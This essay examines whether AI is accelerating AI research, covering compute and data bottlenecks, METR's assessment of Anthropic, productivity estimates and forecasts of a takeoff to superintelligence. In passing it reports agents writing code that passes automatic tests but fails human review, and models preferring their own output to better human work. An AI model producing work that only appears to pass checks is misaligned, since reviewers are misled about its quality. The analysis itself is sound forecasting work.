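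Whitfill and Wu preferred the version with near-frontier experiments, but said the evidence should change people's minds only a little. The data involve a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later found that the ratio differs a great deal between companies. Final training runs took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

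Forethought argues from history that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the number of researchers rose over the same period, and their extra work could have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

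From the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Whether it must is still unknown. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But a change that helps a small model may not help one a million times larger.

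### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A shortage of compute could also delay the benefits of finished research. In the extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, where capability = min(A, T) × T, improving algorithms (A) beyond the level of training compute (T) doesn't raise capability until T increases too.

Suppose automated researchers have raised A to 1,000 while T is still 100, so capability is stuck at 10,000. If training compute then triples every year, capability grows ninefold a year, to 90,000 after one year and 810,000 after two. The company can fully use its new algorithms after slightly more than two years. Until then, further research adds nothing, and progress depends on how fast chips arrive.

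Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for algorithms that suit it, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to think they would. We don't know how to build a superintelligence that lacks only the chips to run it, though we might if algorithms naturally ran ahead of compute. This is probably because nobody gains from looking for algorithms that need more compute than is available, and nobody could check that they worked. Researchers' tendency to look for algorithms they can run makes a complete stall less likely.

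### Learning without enough data

Models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples that experts wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that outperforms them.

Where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts instead. AI research partly works like this too, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster.

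Feedback is much slower in biology than in software. A model can try something, learn from the result and try again 1,440 times a day if each test is a program that takes one minute to run, but only 26 times a year if each test is a cell experiment that takes two weeks. A thousand laboratories could run a thousand experiments at once, but each round would still take two weeks, and the results would be noisier. An AI that improved very quickly at AI research might therefore improve slowly at medicine.

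How much a data shortage would limit progress depends on whether AI can learn to use data better. If Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, a shortage would be serious. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by Ho and others that attributes most of the progress to methods that get more out of the same data. If that is right, data need not become a bottleneck. Skills that models learn from problems with checkable answers might also carry over to other work, though nobody knows how widely.

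### Waiting for training runs

Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each new model needs a three-month run and the runs happen one after another, a company can produce at most four generations a year, even if the research itself takes no time.

Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile, a limit developers would reach around 2027. Developers could still add chips, but without longer runs, the same growth in computing power would increase training compute about 3.6-fold a year, down from about fivefold.

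A company can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model it already has. It can give the model more practice on particular tasks, connect it to better tools, or change how it divides a problem into steps. It can also make training more efficient. If efficiency doubles, a run that took three months can produce an equally capable model in six weeks. The company could instead train for the full three months and get a better model, so faster generations mean smaller improvements. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far improving existing models or making training more efficient can go.

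### How fast compute is growing

All of this matters less if companies keep getting more chips. Epoch AI tracks several measures, which are growing at different rates.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4× |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | about 3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

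The last figure was about 6× in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. Chips are also improving faster at running AI agents than at raw calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. If this continues, the number of AI agents doing research could grow faster than the compute for their experiments, even without better software.

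New chips would help little in a very short takeoff, because a stock of chips that triples every year grows by about a third in three months. A company could immediately move compute to research from other uses, but this would give research not much more than twice what it has now. On OpenAI's figures, cancelling all final training runs would give other research about 11 per cent more compute. Turning away every customer would roughly double the compute for research and training, but would end most of the company's income.

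Leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

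### Power, chips and money

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The company expects capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold. Data centres also need sites, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

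Chips are also scarce. The price of renting one rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand.

Money is a less immediate problem for the leading AI companies. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing is unlikely to be what stops growth first.

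A shortage of compute could hold AI research back within a few years. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of everything the world produces. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require this investment to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise compute will grow more slowly. It will still grow, because even constant spending adds chips, and newer chips do more for the same price.

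### Measuring the bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies measure how well labour replaces compute by giving research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest that a company could instead vary the number of AI agents rather than people, or ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

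The managers' answers would probably not settle the question. In the production function, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.40 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. No manager could notice that difference, yet adding labour can speed up progress without limit if ρ is 0, but by at most a factor of 32 if ρ is −0.2. With a hundred times as much labour, progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, a difference that an experiment might detect. A company could run such an experiment with a hundred times as many agents, though it could not hire a hundred times as many people.

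The result would be informative only if the agents were good enough. METR's agents may have stopped making progress on NanoGPT because they lacked ideas rather than compute. A company could test this by giving some of the stalled agents more chips. If those agents started making progress again, compute was holding them back.

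## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but on average their tasks took about 20 per cent longer with it, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa recounts in a 2026 analysis.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The trial used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that later models do speed developers up. But METR could no longer measure the effect reliably in a randomised trial, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most stay out of a trial, it will underestimate the speedup.

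METR has since relied more on surveys. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), participants gave a median estimate that AI had made them three times as fast, but they said it had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. On one question about value, they estimated a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025 and a twofold increase for March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who builds a web page in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but may have gained little if nobody needed the page.

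AI-written code can also look more finished than it is. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), agents working on tasks from the trial often wrote code that passed automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* estimated that project maintainers would reject roughly half of test-passing code on a different set of tasks.

Employees of AI companies report larger gains than METR's participants did. Anthropic's staff, for example, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do equally well without its AI if its staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought so large a gain very unlikely. METR (2026) had also criticised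 the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

### What the companies report

Company records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products. A securities filing put the share at over 90 per cent in September, according to an October 2026 Infobae article.

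Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be wrong about what counts as leading.

Claude's share of the work is hard to convert into a speedup. If its 26 per cent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The real figure could be lower, because people still supervise Claude, or higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

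OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. Besides the 100-fold growth in the share of research compute that runs coding models, the company published a chart of AI spending per researcher. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads the chart as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That would come to almost $1.9 million over 250 working days, though the true cost to OpenAI may be about a tenth of that if the chart uses customer prices. Researchers who use this much AI presumably find it valuable, but the spending doesn't measure how much more they discover.

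### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller.

Kwa estimates what eight times the code would mean for research. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, research output is

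Y = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, so output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Kwa calls this factor the researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.83 means a researcher with AI gets as much done in a day as they would in 2.83 days without it.

The simple model assumes a particular value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with other values. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning. Researchers can replace much of their other work with code when σ is high, for example by trying ten designs instead of reasoning about which is best.

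| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times the code, and that frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to yield the same amount of code.

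This cancellation only works when the increase is close to eightfold (strictly, e², or 7.4). Infobae reports that Anthropic said in its filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If this is the same measure, Kwa's equations give an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5, 6.7 when it is 1 and 12 when it is 2. The amount of code is therefore a much poorer guide to research output than it was a few months earlier.

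Even the eightfold figure may overstate the increase in useful code. In the 2025 trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about 2. Some of the new code also has little value. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check, and to draw diagrams of how their tasks depend on one another.

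After allowing for these problems, Kwa puts the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions behind that number. The most questionable assumption is probably that researchers divide their time sensibly. If coding with AI is more fun than planning, they may write a lot of code that doesn't help the research.

An uplift of 2.5 makes AI progress less than 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who suggests that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labour to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

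### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

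*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also saw scores for models Anthropic had never released, but did not ask to try them. METR learned the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using each model. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

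The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend line to the scores up to October 2025 and another to the later scores, and the second is 1.9 times as steep.

| What METR compared | Pace relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| The same models under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9× |
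| With all developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | about 2× |

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR changed the assumption about task difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

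METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including those models would distort the comparison. Only the first explanation would weaken the case that progress has doubled.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

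The scores might also reflect a single leap rather than a lasting speedup. Anthropic's Mythos models were much better than their predecessors, so a line through the scores of the older models and Mythos would look steep even if progress had been equally fast before and after the leap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), says that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably believe there was just a single leap. The unreleased models make that much less likely, because they continue along the steeper line.

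AI progress may have both jumped at Mythos and sped up afterwards. dprkay replotted METR's data and found that they also fit this pattern, with a slope after the jump 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, progress accelerated, but less than METR's main analysis suggests. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. The chart has too few models, and its errors are too large, to show which reading is right.

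Another weakness of the AECI is that models now get nearly full marks on many of its benchmarks, which makes the best ones hard to tell apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The AECI also covers little of the work without clear answers, such as choosing what to study or noticing that a result is wrong.

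### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic removed them because it thought they could help other developers go faster.

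Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with the full evidence could disagree.

Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

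Anthropic's public statements earlier in the year were more cautious than METR's finding. In April the company said the acceleration due to AI was well short of a doubling, and in August that it was significant but below a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate of just under 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

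### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. This surprised them so much that they brought their forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027.

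The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and METR's reasons for it are redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. dprkay quotes a third, whose "favored interpretation" is a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what that cause was.

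The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still gets new posts. In 2024, the best scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links this to the first reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models produced nearly all of that acceleration. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and then stayed constant.

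Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak in 2024. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. This would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, since some of those developers had already sped up before October 2025.

The explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than its continuation. METR itself thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but its claim is about why progress was still fast a year later. It had internal measurements that could in principle separate the effect of a new training method from that of AI labour, though the public can't check whether they do. From the published evidence alone, it is fairly likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, but the 80 per cent figure is little more than an informed guess.

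Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that anyone who accepts that progress doubled must revise their beliefs about self-improvement, in a way that depends on the cause. If AI caused the doubling, better models add more research labour than people thought, and a shortage of experimental compute has not yet cancelled the benefit. If AI didn't cause it, researchers made more progress than expected for the same effort, so improvements to AI were easier to find. Davidson sees the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

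### From twice the progress to tenfold faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better software, and compute has not sped up. Suppose software used to supply half of the progress. If total progress was two units a year, one came from compute and one from software. Doubling the total to four means that software must now supply three, so software progress has tripled. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must have risen 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
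2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important in a Cobb–Douglas function, progress rises with the square root of labour. For progress to double, labour must rise fourfold, and for it to triple, ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold for this reason.

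Cotra's third step is a rough judgement, but it is reasonable under the Jones model. If β is 0.4 and the faster pace has already added one extra doubling of efficiency, labour must rise by a further factor of 1.32², or 1.74, to make up for it, so a sixfold uplift would have to become tenfold.

Tenfold here refers to how fast researchers work. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less than this speedup.

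The result depends heavily on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The table below shows what the first two steps give for different values of that share, assuming software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress.

| Pace of progress due to AI | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5–1.6× | 2.1–2.6× |
| 1.7× | 2.1–2.4× | 4.2–5.8× |
| 2× | 2.5–3× | 6.3–9× |
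| 3× | 4–5× | 16–25× |

METR would not be surprised by any total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, so its report is roughly compatible with both an uplift of 2 and an uplift of 25. With an acceleration of 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use, the first two steps give an uplift of only about 5.

The ninefold uplift for tripling software progress is also based on equal weights for labour and experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the uplift needed is 7.4-fold. It is larger if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. In Forethought's production function, tripling the pace takes 12 times the labour when ρ is −0.2 and 22 times when it is −0.4. When ρ is −1, no amount of labour would be enough. Davidson therefore thinks the report rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. That conclusion again depends on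 AI having caused most of the acceleration.

Cotra notes that tenfold is close to Anthropic staff's own estimates. In October, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But these estimates came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Given how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial were about their own speed, and how wide the range of possible uplifts is, the match adds little support for the tenfold figure.

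If labour and compute are weighted equally, a tenfold labour uplift raises total research effort only about threefold. Self-improvement sustains itself only if each ECI point gained raises total effort by at least about 15 per cent. A tenfold labour uplift would therefore not by itself show that self-improvement can sustain itself.

### Judgement and messy work

In April, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Kwa). METR similarly found in the autumn that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

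Judgement is harder to test than coding because the right answer may not be known for years. Baig, Joren and Benton tried to avoid this problem in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models; two scored near chance and one scored below it.

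Guessing would give 50 per cent. On 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points either way, so the test is too small to show whether newer models have become worse. But it gives no sign that their judgement has improved along with their benchmark scores. If models had become much better than the experts at picking good research, agreement with the experts would be the wrong measure.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people,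 which would be a serious fault in a system that had to choose between research directions.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of Epoch AI's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two have about the same ECI score. So models with similar ECI scores can differ greatly in useful work. The same is presumably true of the AECI, so Anthropic's models could be improving faster or more slowly at real research than at benchmarks.

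Counting discoveries measures research output more directly. In an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But AI companies keep many of their best results secret, and a count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer.

AI agents do much better when they can measure their own success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes agents that did alignment research at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

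This is compatible with poor scores on *TASTE*, because the agents didn't need to know beforehand which ideas were good. They could try each one on a small model and see whether the bad behaviour became rarer. Suppose one idea in 50 works. Testing all 50 costs $1,000 at $20 per test, but $50 million if each test needs a $1 million training run. In the second case, a researcher who can narrow the list to five saves $45 million.

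## How long would the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence take?

If AI could choose research ideas as well as it tests them, it could take over AI research entirely. Forecasts of the time from then to superintelligence range from a few months to decades. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because forecasters are measuring different intervals.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, measures takeoff from the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. People might still choose most of the experiments then. Other forecasters start when AI can do all AI research, which usually comes later, so the takeoff they report is shorter. Still others measure takeoff by changes in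 the world economy, which might come well before superintelligence or only afterwards.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't forecast the takeoff itself, because its model doesn't separate programming from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. When the takeoff begins is a separate question, and the date is also very uncertain. METR points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

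Subtracting one forecast date from another can mislead too. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives median dates about three years apart for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. The automated coder arrives in 2028 and expert-level AI in 2029 in the first, 2030 and 2040 in the second, and 2035 and 2036 in the third. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, six years apart, but the waits are one, ten and one years, so the median wait is one year.

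### A mediocre self-improver before a great one

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. An AI that speeds up research by 10 per cent should come first, then one that doubles its speed, and then one that makes it ten times as fast. Developers compete, so they will use each one as soon as it is worth using. An AI that is great at improving AI would then arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

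Yudkowsky's main counterexample is how quickly humans surpassed chimpanzees. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear late and suddenly, as a by-product. AI developers, by contrast, aim for useful abilities from the start and get paid for partial success.

Christiano turned the argument into a prediction about economic growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, several times faster than today. It could easily fit into Bostrom's moderate class, which AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's definition. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

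The first half of the argument has held up well. If METR is right that AI has helped to roughly double Anthropic's pace, a mediocre self-improver already exists. The economic prediction remains open, and it could fail even if the technology advances smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI might have little effect on total output until it is nearly powerful enough to transform the economy. Suppose AI starts out producing 0.1 per cent of world output, and its output grows fivefold a year while the rest of the economy's stays constant. World output is only 62 per cent higher after four years, but it rises 2.5-fold in the fifth. That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

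Christiano's argument is also stronger evidence against a sudden jump than against a fast takeoff. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself has to come before one that is great at it, but the gap might be only a few months. Forecasters need a model to estimate that gap.

### The compute-centric model of 2023

In 2023, Tom Davidson published one of the first detailed takeoff models, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Davidson estimated the compute needed to train human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. He then divided AI research into many tasks and asked how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing them all. As AI takes over tasks in the model, it speeds up software and hardware research, so the remaining gap in effective compute closes faster.

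Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years. If automation raises average growth to a hundredfold a year, it takes two. The time therefore depends on the width of the gap and on how much partly automated research speeds up growth.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the same model puts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model is much less informative about what happens afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson never claimed that the model handles the period after full automation well, and Epoch AI never claimed this about GATE, its similar model.

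### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts at the stage where the 2023 model is weakest. It assumes that a company has just replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Three quantities then largely determine the outcome.

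The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AIs start doing the research. In a simple version of the Jones model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, which gives 15. Faster thinking helps more because, unlike adding researchers, it doesn't lead to more duplicated work. A survey of five human AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Forethought's median estimate is 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AIs will already have found some of the easy improvements.

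The returns to research effort, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall as software approaches its limits.

Estimates of the distance to those limits are mostly guesswork. A person learns everything they know with roughly 10²⁴ operations in the brain, while training the first fully automated researcher might take 10²⁸. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would then need about 10,000 times less computation, with a plausible range of 100 to a million. Software might also learn more efficiently than people do, because a brain sees very little data for its number of synapses, experts spend most of their lives on things other than their speciality, and AIs could share what they know directly. Forethought guesses that such advantages would save another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

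Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the two ranges add up to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. Forethought then ran many simulations with values drawn from all these ranges.

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

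Thirty years of AI progress could not happen in one year in this model, because software would reach its limits first. Forethought thinks progress that fast would require a major new paradigm that made AI far more capable without a matching rise in effective compute.

The initial speed-up contributes more than the feedback loop. By Forethought's measure, software used to double every three months, and at eight times that pace it doubles every 11 days. If the faster pace held for a year without accelerating, it would bring eight years of software progress. Software has supplied about half of all AI progress, so this equals four years of overall progress, already more than three. The feedback loop adds less because, at the median, r starts so close to 1 that it soon falls below 1 and progress begins to slow.

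It is unclear whether three years of progress would produce superintelligence. It took about three years to go from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress would turn a company's 30,000 AI researchers into 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. Each would also be better than the top human expert, by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. To count an AI as superintelligent, the AI Futures Project requires only twice the gap between top and median experts, but across nearly every cognitive task, not just AI research.

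### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the background paper to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI's help or more compute, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. The last column below gives the result for their median figures, assuming the speed-up rises by a steady percentage as the work gets done.

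| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× to 25× | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 1.9 months |

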